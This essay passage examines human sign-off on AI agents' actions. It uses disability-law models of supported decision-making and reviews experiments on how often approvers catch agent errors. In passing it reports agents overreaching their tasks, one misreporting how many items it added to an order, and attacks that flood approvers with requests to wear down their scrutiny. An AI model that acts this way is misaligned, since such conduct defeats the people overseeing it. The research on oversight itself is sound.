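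Lawyers call this a functional test because it examines how a person reaches a decision. Older laws relied on a person's status, such as being a psychiatric patient, or treated an unreasonable choice as a sign of incapacity. The UN committee rejects the functional test too. It doubts that assessors can tell what is happening in another person's mind, and it considers the test discriminatory because disabled people are more likely to fail it. Disabled people are also more likely to be tested, because those who depend on carers have their choices watched, while other people can make ruinous decisions in private without anyone asking whether they understood them.

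### A standard that rises with risk

The bioethicist James Drane argued in the 1980s that someone should need more ability to make a more dangerous choice, and he proposed three standards. A patient who accepts a safe and effective treatment need only be aware of their situation and agree. When the benefits are less certain, the patient must understand the options. A patient who refuses a treatment that would save their life must also appreciate what refusing means for them and give a rational basis for the decision.

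The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar sliding scale in *Deciding for Others*. In their view, a test of competence has to balance respecting a person's choices against protecting the person from the consequences. The more harm a choice is likely to do, the more sure others should be that the person is capable of making it.

The objection is that a patient could then be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Suppose a man with pneumonia has a moderate grasp of what antibiotics do and what will happen without them. He meets the lower standard for accepting treatment, so the doctor treats him if he says yes. But he fails the higher standard for refusing it, so if he says no, somebody else consents for him. His decision therefore counts only if he agrees with his doctor. Buchanan and Brock accept this asymmetry because the two answers carry very different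 risks. Critics reply that the man understands the same facts whichever answer he gives.

Another version of the sliding scale keeps the required ability fixed but asks for stronger evidence of it when more is at stake. A doctor might accept the man's yes after a short conversation but, after a no, question him further or ask a colleague to see him. This version is easier to defend because the doctor responds to doubt by finding out more, without requiring greater ability from the patient. But if the doubt persists, the doctor may still reject the man's refusal, even though his consent would have been accepted.

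### Supporters, circles and co-decision-makers

A person may have one supporter or several. A "circle of support" is a group, usually family and friends, that meets regularly with the person and helps with a range of decisions. Supporters can also divide the work, with one helping with money and another with housing. Kohn points out that having several supporters makes exploitation less likely because the person is less isolated.

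Ireland has an intermediate arrangement. Under its Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, a person can appoint a co-decision-maker, and the two jointly make the decisions covered by their agreement. If they disagree, the co-decision-maker must go along with the person's wishes unless it is reasonably foreseeable that doing so will seriously harm that person or someone else. British Columbia uses a looser test, which lets a representative depart from the person's current wishes when following them would be unreasonable.

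The choice of test matters because a relative who thinks an expensive holiday is foolish might persuade a court that paying for it would be unreasonable, but could rarely show that it would do serious harm. The Irish rule lets the co-decision-maker veto seriously harmful decisions while leaving the person free to spend money unwisely.

### Undue influence and thin evidence

Kohn is one of the most useful critics of supported decision-making because she supports its aims. In 2013 she and her colleagues found almost no evidence of how people in supported arrangements actually make decisions, how the arrangements affect them, or whether the decisions are good. They warned that support could leave people more open to manipulation, coercion or abuse. A guardian answers to a court, but a supporter may steer someone in private and then present the result as that person's own choice.

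By 2021 many American states had passed laws to promote supported decision-making, and her complaint had become more specific. She argued that most of these laws gave legal standing to supporters and new rights to third parties but did little for disabled people themselves. She would rather have the law stop courts from removing a right that someone can exercise with support, and have public money spent on making good support available.

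Defenders of supported decision-making reply that guardians exploit people too, so the risk of abuse can't rule out support without also ruling out guardianship. They also point to safeguards such as the Texas rule that anyone who knows of a support agreement and suspects abuse must report it. Those are fair points, but such safeguards rely on someone noticing the abuse. A supporter who slowly talks an elderly aunt into changing her will may leave no sign that a bank or a doctor would see.

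The later evidence is modest. For *Self-Advocate and Family Member Experiences With Supported Decision Making* (2024), Dean, Hagiwara and colleagues held five focus groups with 27 adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities and 16 family members. The study helps fill a gap in knowledge about how families use support, but focus groups can't show whether support leads to better decisions. *A realist review of medication optimisation of community dwelling service users* notes that research on supported decision-making in serious mental illness is rare. In the few interview studies it covers, the timing and type of support affected people's confidence and sense of control. Some people who made their own decisions when well wanted to entrust them to professionals during acute illness.

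### Medical AI in the doctor's place

Kerr and Gruben noticed that patients were gaining authority as health services moved from substitute towards supported decision-making, while doctors were beginning to lose it because hospitals were adopting AI. In some specialties, the AI in effect made the diagnosis instead of supporting the doctor's. They therefore compared medical AI to a substitute decision-maker and the doctor to a patient under guardianship.

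Kerr and Gruben explain the change with an idea from Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. In an "agentic shift", people stop seeing themselves as responsible for a decision and start carrying out someone else's. Their example is a driver with a navigation app, who soon follows its instructions even when the car is clearly heading the wrong way. The driver can still overrule the app but seldom does. Kerr and Gruben expect doctors who rely on diagnostic AI to behave similarly, and they recommend that developers design such systems to support doctors, who would keep making the decisions.

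This was a hypothesis, and Kerr and Gruben supported it mostly by analogy. Part of the analogy is weak. They extend the dignity of risk to doctors, who they say need freedom to follow their medical understanding instead of a machine's record. But patients who take risks with their own health bear those risks themselves, while a doctor who overrules a more accurate system puts the patient at risk. A doctor's independence is worth protecting only if it benefits patients, and Kerr and Gruben do give some reasons to think it can. For instance, if most diagnoses on file come from machines, doctors may find it hard to check the data used to train the next system, and they may lose the skill to do so.

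Their distinction is still useful for sign-off because it depends on who actually makes the decision. If a physician approves every renewal an agent proposes without considering it, the physician formally has the final say, but the agent has become the substitute decision-maker. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about lenders that rely heavily on a credit score.

Very little later work applies supported decision-making to AI agents, and none appears to use it to decide which of an agent's actions need approval. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) uses conservatorship, the American term for guardianship over someone's affairs, as an analogy for a future in which AI makes humanity's decisions. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) notes that agentic AI can still serve as a supportive tool in some situations.

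The closest experiment concerns decisions near the end of life. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in Singapore to train an AI agent to speak for them if they could no longer do so. In five scenarios, such as an incurable cancer, the agent decided whether they would want resuscitation. Participants agreed with it 86.7% of the time. Research that Sim and colleagues cite found that human proxies get patients' wishes wrong in about a third of cases, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the participants had just told the agent what they valued and were judging its answers while well. Even at that rate of agreement, the agent would be wrong in more than one in eight decisions about life and death. Some participants wanted it only to help them work out their own views. Others imagined a proxy whose decisions would need human sign-off,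 which is closer to substituted than to supported decision-making.

### When the agent is the one who gets help

Sign-off rules could borrow from disability law by treating an agent as the law treats a person whose capacity is in doubt. No disability lawyer has proposed setting a sign-off threshold this way, so the comparison is an inference, and it holds only in part. The nearest published idea is in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), which considers making an AI system the ward of a human guardian who would manage its affairs. That proposal is mainly about who answers for the system's obligations. It also fits sign-off poorly because a guardian owes a duty to the ward, whereas someone approving an agent's refunds owes it to the shop and its customers.

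Judging capacity separately for each decision also suits the oversight of AI agents. An agent that can pay a regular electricity bill may be unable to judge a disputed one, just as a person may be able to manage their shopping but not the sale of a house. Hospitals similarly entrust trainees with one activity at a time.

The duty to help someone make a decision before taking it away also applies to agents, and companies may find it the most useful part of supported decision-making. An assessor must try a simpler explanation before concluding that someone can't understand. Similarly, a company would give an agent missing information or clearer instructions before sending its decisions to a person. Suppose a refund agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, and four-fifths of those errors happen because it can't see whether the customer has returned the parcel. Access to the warehouse records would cut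 its error rate to 1%. That is below the 1.4% at which sign-off by an approver who catches half the errors becomes worthwhile, so better information could replace the approver.

The four-part test can serve as a checklist, although an agent's account of its reasoning is weak evidence that the agent passes. A better test is to change the facts, for example by giving the agent two invoices that are identical except that one has already been paid, and see whether it proposes different actions. To test retention, a company could state a spending limit at the start of a long task and check whether the agent still stays within it 200 steps later. These checks examine how the agent decides, unlike a benchmark score, which is more like a status, or a correct answer, which is only an outcome. The fruit-fly laboratory nearly accepted a faulty method because it had looked only at the outcome.

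The regular reviews used in supported decision-making also suit AI agents, but an agent's permission to act alone should expire, as it does under Utah's 12-month contracts. Restrictions on a person, by contrast, should end as soon as possible unless someone can justify renewing them.

That reversal follows from the first thing that doesn't transfer, the presumption of capacity. The law presumes that adults can decide for themselves because wrongly taking away that right seriously injures them. Waiting for approval doesn't injure an agent in a comparable way, although it may injure the people waiting for the agent's work. A person therefore keeps authority unless they more likely than not lack capacity, but the refund agent, with the same approver, would need 98.6% confidence before paying a $500 refund alone. These thresholds measure different things, but they show how far apart the starting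 points are.

The duty to respect a person's own will doesn't transfer to AI agents either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) defines an AI agent as something designed to achieve another party's objectives. If a shop's agent prefers generous refunds, the shop has no duty to honour that preference, and the agent has no claim to the dignity of risk with the shop's money. For the same reason, the agent doesn't get the final say. In supported decision-making, the supporter advises and the supported person decides, whereas an approver can veto the agent's decisions. Sign-off is closer to guardianship in that respect, which is acceptable for an agent.

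The sliding scale works better for agents than for patients. Armesto and Kolb's rule that an agent needs more confidence for more severe actions works the same way. Such a scale can allow one choice but not its opposite, which troubles philosophers when the chooser is a patient but is harmless when it is an agent. A shop can let its agent grant refunds but send every refusal to a person, or do the reverse, without wronging the agent. The shop only has to consider whether wrongly granting a refund or wrongly refusing one would be worse.

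### When the person is the one who gets help

The second way to use the model is to treat the human as the supported person. The agent gathers information, explains the options and carries out the choice, but the account holder decides. This fits the law more closely, because the account holder has the rights that supported decision-making exists to protect. *Delegation Rights* (2026) makes the related point that an agent's authority to operate an account derives from the account holder.

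Professional approvers decide on behalf of someone else. A physician reviewing prescription renewals needs good explanations as much as an account holder does, but the physician's final say is a duty that the state can reassign. A better record for its agent doesn't entitle a company to remove account holders' final say over their own money.

*Cognitive Accessibility Research Modules* (2026), an early draft from the web standards body W3C, begins to describe what such support could look like online. Users choose a helper and decide whether that helper can only give advice, can cancel a decision, or must approve it first. A user could get help with groceries and still keep cigarette purchases private. The draft also suggests laying out options in a table for people who can't hold many details in mind, and asking a question, such as "Can I leave at any time?", to check whether the user has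 understood the terms.

W3C mostly has human helpers in mind, so applying these ideas to agents is again an inference, but they suggest a better approval request. Instead of "Pay $340 to Northside Dental? Yes/No", an agent could show what the payment is for, how it compares with the last bill, what happens if the user waits a week, and how to reach someone they trust. A question to test the user's understanding would be worth asking before a large or unusual payment. If the agent asked one before every payment, users would soon just click through it, and W3C already warns that constant requests for consent can burden helpers.

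The agent must also explain without steering the user, so Kohn's worry about undue influence applies here too. The company behind an agent may profit from the user's decisions. A bank that earns overdraft fees, for example, has a reason to make its agent play down the risks of overdrafts. Steering can also come from the model itself. Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate* (2026) reported on a study of AI-written stories in which characters with intellectual disabilities had more supervision and less say in decisions. The study covered fiction rather than financial advice, but a developer should still check whether information about a user's disability leads an agent to offer fewer choices.

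Steering is easier to measure in software than in a family, because a company can show the same options to many users in different orders, while nobody can rerun a conversation between an aunt and her nephew. If 70% of users choose to pay now when that option comes first and only 40% when it comes last, the order determines what a good share of them choose. But this test finds only the kinds of steering that someone thinks to test for, and a personal agent that has learned what persuades one user would be much harder to examine.

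### Paying bills for someone with early dementia

In this invented example, Ruth, a retired teacher with early dementia, wants an agent to pay her bills, and her son David is willing to help. Most of her bills are routine, but she also gives $60 a month to a bird charity, which David considers a waste. Then a roofer sends an invoice for $1,800, and the agent finds no record of any work. The table applies three legal models to these payments. It assumes that a guardian would have authority over all of Ruth's finances, and its co-decision column uses the Irish rule on disagreement. The table's description of how an agent would fit into each model is inference.

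| Payment | Substitution: David is guardian | Co-decision: Ruth and David decide together | Support: Ruth decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, $90 | The agent pays under David's standing permission | The agent pays under their joint standing permission | The agent pays under Ruth's standing permission |
| Bird charity, $60 | David decides, and should take Ruth's wishes and values into account | David may object but must go along with Ruth | Ruth decides, and David need not know |
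| Roofer, $1,800 | David approves or refuses | Both must approve, and David may refuse if paying would foreseeably cause serious harm | The agent explains its doubts, and Ruth pays, refuses or asks for help |

The electricity bill goes through the same way under all three models, so they differ only in the few payments that need judgement. Under the support model, the agent could tell Ruth that it can't find a quote from the roofer or an earlier payment to the firm, and offer to ask the firm for proof. Ruth may have chosen in advance to have any payment above $500 delayed by a day and a message sent to David. If she then remembers hiring the roofer and still wants to pay, the agent pays.

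The choice of model also changes what counts as an error. Suppose the agent refers 24 unusual payments in a year. Four are frauds, and Ruth wants the other 20, but David thinks six of those are foolish. As her guardian, he refuses those six along with the four frauds. He has stopped ten bad payments and no good ones by his own standard, but by Ruth's he has stopped four frauds and refused six of the 20 payments she wanted, a false rejection rate of 30%. The formula for a sign-off threshold can't determine which count is right, because somebody has to decide whose view defines a wrong payment before anyone can estimate an error rate.

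Under support, Ruth might approve a fraud that David would have stopped. That risk could justify co-decision for large payments to new recipients, especially if she agrees to this while she is well, but it doesn't justify giving David control of the bird charity. Also, not everyone in Ruth's position would want as much control as possible. Huang and Simão (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, showed storyboards of possible AI agents to older adults and their caregivers. People in the early stages of cognitive decline wanted agents that would ease the burden they felt they were becoming. Ruth might happily let the agent handle everything routine so that David can visit without going through her post.

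At some point Ruth may no longer understand a particular payment, however well the agent explains it. The agent shouldn't decide whether this has happened. If she asks the same question three times, she may still be able to weigh the answer when the agent repeats it, and English law doesn't treat a short memory as incapacity. The agent could pause the payment and contact whoever Ruth has named for this purpose, who could arrange an assessment limited to that kind of decision. Pausing rent or heating payments could do more harm than a mistaken payment, so Ruth could authorise those bills in advance, up to a set amount.

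If David eventually becomes Ruth's guardian, the payments she made with support will help him judge what she would have wanted. Ten years of gifts to the bird charity are better evidence than a form she filled in once, provided the agent recorded her choices and didn't nudge her into making them.

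## How often human approvers catch mistakes

Sign-off helps only if the approver stops enough of the wrong proposals. In the refund agent example, the shop broke even when its employee caught about 35% of them. In recent experiments, people who had to approve an agent's actions caught from about one error in seven to three in four.

### Anthropic's trial

In August 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with Claude Code and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not that it was about their approvals.

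Human testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With so many testers, chance would probably move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the planted prompt appeared.

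The 13.6% figure may not apply to other approvers. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. The testers were working in a study, with none of their own files or customers at risk, and someone protecting a real project might read more carefully. Approving a command in the middle of other work also differs from reviewing prescriptions or payments, which may be the approver's whole job.

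The choice of commands also favored the automated check, because the danger was visible in the commands themselves. Auto mode did much worse on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests, where the danger depended on what the user had meant. Real users might do better than the check in such cases because they know what they asked for, but this trial didn't test that.

Each tester met only one planted command, so the trial gives an average for the group but can't show how individuals differ. Everyone may catch about one dangerous command in seven, or one tester in seven may catch nearly all of them. In the first case a company would need better prompts, and in the second it could choose better approvers. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so some of those who stopped the dangerous one may have been refusing many commands rather than recognizing the danger.

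### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic suspects that many approve prompts by reflex, which may be right, but the approval rate doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch. If ten prompts in a thousand are dangerous, a user who rejects 30 of the thousand may have stopped all ten or none of them.

Many users have also stopped seeing some of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

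Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It examined only sessions that its safety software had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

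The users in this comparison were not randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was not yet the default, so most people using it had chosen it, and they may have had different skills or worked on different tasks. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the software flagged in each mode, and Anthropic doesn't publish those totals. If the software flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, there would be about six seriously harmful manual sessions and seven auto mode ones, and auto mode's advantage would disappear.

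*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who made 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

The reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months. But the agents also received updates during 2025, and approvals should rise if their code improved. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality. They think habit explains the pattern better than earned trust, since reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. This is suggestive, but better code would also need fewer comments.

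### Catch rates in other experiments

People without a software background did much better than Anthropic's testers in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and about 6% of the necessary ones.

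Some of the approvals that Yan counted as misses may not have been mistakes. Of the participants who reviewed every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Nobody had asked for the phone call, but many travellers would welcome it. As with Ruth's payments, the catch rate depends on who decides which actions are wrong.

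Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied approval requests that can look harmless on their own in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the filename is ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice data. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt stopped 45% of the unsafe requests.

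Programmers also miss mistakes in finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers use an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The programmers found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). They knew the tests covered only basic functions. But Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers sometimes treat passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

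| Experiment | Approvers | Wrong proposals they met | Share caught | Sound proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | 2 hidden defects in 6 tasks, plus 2 visible ones | 39% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 in 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 in 18 | 59.6% | 6% |

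Approvers caught the smallest share of errors in the experiment where errors were rarest. The people and tasks differed too much between experiments for a strict comparison, but the rarity of errors could plausibly explain the low catch rate. Someone who sees a bad proposal every few minutes has reason to keep checking, while someone who has just approved 50 good ones may stop. If so, the experiments with frequent errors overstate the share of a good agent's errors that people would catch, and an approver's catch rate may fall as the agent improves.

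*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a small study of real laboratory work, also found low rates. In three experiments run by a human and several agents, the human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the subordinate agents introduced. Other agents were also looking for errors and may have caught many first, so a person checking alone might have found more.

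### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, especially one that is usually right. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots either overlooked problems that the automation had missed or followed its faulty prompts. Error rates reached around 55%, even when the pilots had the information to catch the fault.

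People can also miss mistakes in an agent's account of its work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. In one case, the agent reported adding three items to a food order, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed that it had added only two. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

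Approvers often feel confident when they have missed a mistake. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five in 79% of the failed tasks with hidden defects. Yan's participants felt in control under all three arrangements tested, including the one that blocked the least overreach. An organisation therefore can't find out how well its approvers are doing by asking them.

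Older research mostly looked at people who took advice from AI. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This doesn't settle whether sign-off is worthwhile. If a doctor is right 90% of the time, an AI 80% and the two together 85%, the combination is worse than the doctor but still better than the AI alone. All errors also count equally in the average, whereas sign-off is mainly meant to stop serious ones.

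Approvers hired for their expertise may lose some of it over time and become worse at catching mistakes. The World Economic Forum article gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them. Such a lawyer may be less likely to notice what a draft has left out.

Some evidence suggests that skill matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners resolved 17%, though these groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The evidence here that relying on AI erodes skills is weaker, consisting mainly of the article's argument and remarks such as that of one interviewee, who described their own coding skills to Dissanayake and colleagues as "getting rusty".

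The article suggests regular practice without the AI as a remedy, just as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. A physician could decide one renewal in 20 before seeing the agent's proposal, which would also show how often the two disagree when neither influences the other. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke discuss this kind of prior judgement as a way to keep people thinking in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* They warn that people must still make sense of the AI's separate analysis afterwards, and that reasoning backwards from its answer can introduce bias.

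### What raises the catch rate

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), explains that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is and whether the available interventions work. An approval prompt mostly affects how detectable errors are. The best evidence on this comes from Hossain and colleagues, who compared four displays, with 20 people using each.

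| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Sound requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

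Most of the gain came from giving people more facts. In the last display, a short statement explained that the attachment came from raw invoice data and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The statement may have helped further, but the estimated gain over the log is uncertain enough to include no effect. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people missed seven of 30 cases with each of the last two displays.

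A fuller display also takes longer to read, so it may not be worthwhile for small decisions. Suppose the refund shop's error rate is 2%, a wrong refund costs $500, and the fullest display doubles the reading time, raising the cost of a review from $3 to $6. Compared with no review, the short description would save about 68 cents per refund and the fullest display only 19 cents. If a wrong refund cost $5,000, the short description would save about $41 and the fullest display about $68. The shop should therefore use the fullest display only for its largest refunds.

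Other research supports showing approvers what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files contributed to 31 of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action. That seems sensible, but it is an untested proposal.

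A clearer display doesn't always improve people's judgment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The study was small, but it is a good reason to measure catch rates after changing an approval prompt instead of relying on users' opinions.

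**Fewer prompts** should help if fatigue causes the missed errors. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial suggests that they do help, but Yan's experiment shows that they may not be enough. In one group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left ten for the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the people who judged all 18 actions. The session lasted only about eleven minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to build up.

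A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They received about 11 prompts each but blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those asked to approve every action. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask, and when it did, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. Yan's data don't show why. People may have felt safer because they had set rules, or those who chose "ask" may already have been more willing to say yes.

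A limit on approval prompts can also protect against deliberate overload. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire approvers out or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. An attacker who can make an agent send 60 trivial requests may get the sixty-first approved without much scrutiny. Pausing the agent after an unusual burst of requests would be safer than asking the same tired person to keep reviewing them.

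**Approving plans** lets people correct a bad idea before the agent acts on it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents asked for confirmation only at the end of a task. Users reject many plans, but not necessarily the ones they should, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research in which involving users in planning did not lead to appropriate trust. Approving a sound plan also doesn't help if the agent later departs from it, as the agent with the invoices did. Plan approval is best used to supplement sign-off on consequential steps.

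Spending more time is associated with better results, but the evidence doesn't show that it causes them. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of the difference may be the time it took to fix what they had found. Taking longer to respond also doesn't necessarily mean spending longer on the review. The code reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in their earlier reviews and 13.5 hours in their later ones, but commented less in the later ones. An organisation that wants more careful reviews should reduce the number each person handles, because a longer deadline may only lengthen the queue.

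Feedback may also help. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. The study had no group without feedback, so practice could explain some of the gain. The effect of seeing an error may be brief. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a sound task came in between.

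### Testing an organisation's own approvers

Published catch rates vary too much for an organisation to borrow one. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from a group that includes a former acting head of the American national bank regulator, recommend measuring it directly. The organisation occasionally gives approvers a proposal that it knows to be wrong and that the software will block even if they approve it. For the refund shop, the test could work like this:

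1. Staff collect wrong refunds that the agent has really proposed and change the names and amounts.
2. The software places them among genuine requests, in the same format, about once in every 200.
3. It records the approver's decision and how long it took, and makes sure no money moves.
4. It tells the approver soon afterwards that the request was a test, so that they learn from it and don't follow it up with a customer.
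5. A second person rechecks a sample of the genuine refunds that approvers refused, to estimate the rate of false rejections.

Real mistakes make better test cases than invented ones, which may be too obvious. The test cases also need clear answers, because an approver who lets a refund through hasn't clearly failed if experienced staff can't agree that it was wrong. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports only moderate agreement among reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not.

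The tests should be rare, or approvers will start looking for them and catch more errors than usual. If ten approvers each handle 200 refunds a day, one test in every 200 refunds gives the shop 200 results in 20 working days. If they catch 60, the team's catch rate is about 30%, give or take six points. At $3 a review, the tests cost $600 in reviewing time, much less than the $2,490 the shop would lose on every thousand refunds by unknowingly relying on approvers who catch only one error in ten.

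The same results are much less informative about individuals. An approver who catches six of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Punishing people on such thin evidence would be unfair and would encourage them to refuse anything doubtful. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. The shop could instead use the results to see which errors the whole team misses, and whether it misses more of them late in a shift.

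Hsu and colleagues would also track how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject a proposal. These figures are easy to collect, and a sudden fall in reading time can warn that people have stopped checking carefully. If the records show that people accept proposals by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent by the greater autonomy it has in practice, even if its settings require approval. That would stop a bank from counting sign-off as a safeguard merely because its software has an approval button.

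Hsu and colleagues leave open whether planted errors predict how people handle unusual real cases. An organisation can check this against its own records. Suppose approvers catch 60% of planted wrong refunds, and independent checks show that the agent proposes 20 wrong refunds in every thousand. Approvers should then miss about eight of those 20. If an audit of the completed refunds shows that they missed 16, they are catching only about a fifth of the real errors, and the planted ones are too easy to spot.

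## How much evidence shows that an agent is reliable enough

An approver's decisions are also evidence about the agent. If a shop's staff check 250 refunds and find nothing wrong, the shop has some evidence that its agent is reliable, but not proof that it never makes mistakes. An agent that gets one refund in 500 wrong would still get all 250 right about three times in five.

### What a record can rule out

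If an agent errs with probability p, and each error is independent of the others, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n

Dividing 3 by the number of cases an agent has handled without an error gives an approximate upper bound on its error rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound is about 1.2% after 250 error-free cases and 0.3% after 1,000. If the true error rate were above the bound, an error-free run of that length would occur less than one time in 20. Each error found raises the bound.

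| Errors found | 95% upper bound after 250 cases | 95% upper bound after 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 6.2% | 1.6% |

The rules that the Utah Department of Commerce describes for Legion Health's agent allow four disagreements with physicians in the first 250 renewals and nine in the next 1,000. The pass marks are 98% and 99% agreement, but an agent that only just passed could still have, at 95% confidence, a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6% in the first stage and 1.6% in the second.

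Luck also strongly affects which agents pass. An agent with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass the first stage about 13% of the time, while one with a rate of 1% would fail it about 11% of the time. If a company could restart the count after each failed attempt, the 3% agent would have an even chance of passing within five attempts. The rule should therefore limit the number of attempts or combine the results from all of them.

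The more a shop could lose on a decision, the more error-free cases it needs to see before it drops sign-off. If an approver catches half the errors, sign-off on a refund that could lose the shop $500 is worthwhile when the agent's error rate is above 1.4%. To show that the rate is lower, the shop needs about 215 cases without an error. For a $5,000 refund, the threshold is 0.14%, and the shop needs about 2,100 cases. Doctronic's agent completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months. At that pace, even an agent that made no errors would take nearly four years to complete the 3,000 cases needed to show an error rate below 0.1%, and Utah's contracts can last only three years.

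Waiting for the upper bound to fall below the threshold is cautious. The rule of lowest expected cost instead uses the average estimate of the error rate. If every error rate seemed equally likely before the trial, that estimate is about 0.4% after 250 cases without an error, a third of the upper bound. A shop that can absorb the losses from mistakes could reasonably rely on the average estimate. The upper bound is the better guide where one mistake could ruin the shop or kill a patient.

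Both figures hold only if approvers catch every error. If they catch half, a run of 250 refunds with no errors caught shows that the error rate is below about 2.4%, and the shop would need about 430 such refunds to show that the rate is below its 1.4% threshold.

### Agreement and correctness

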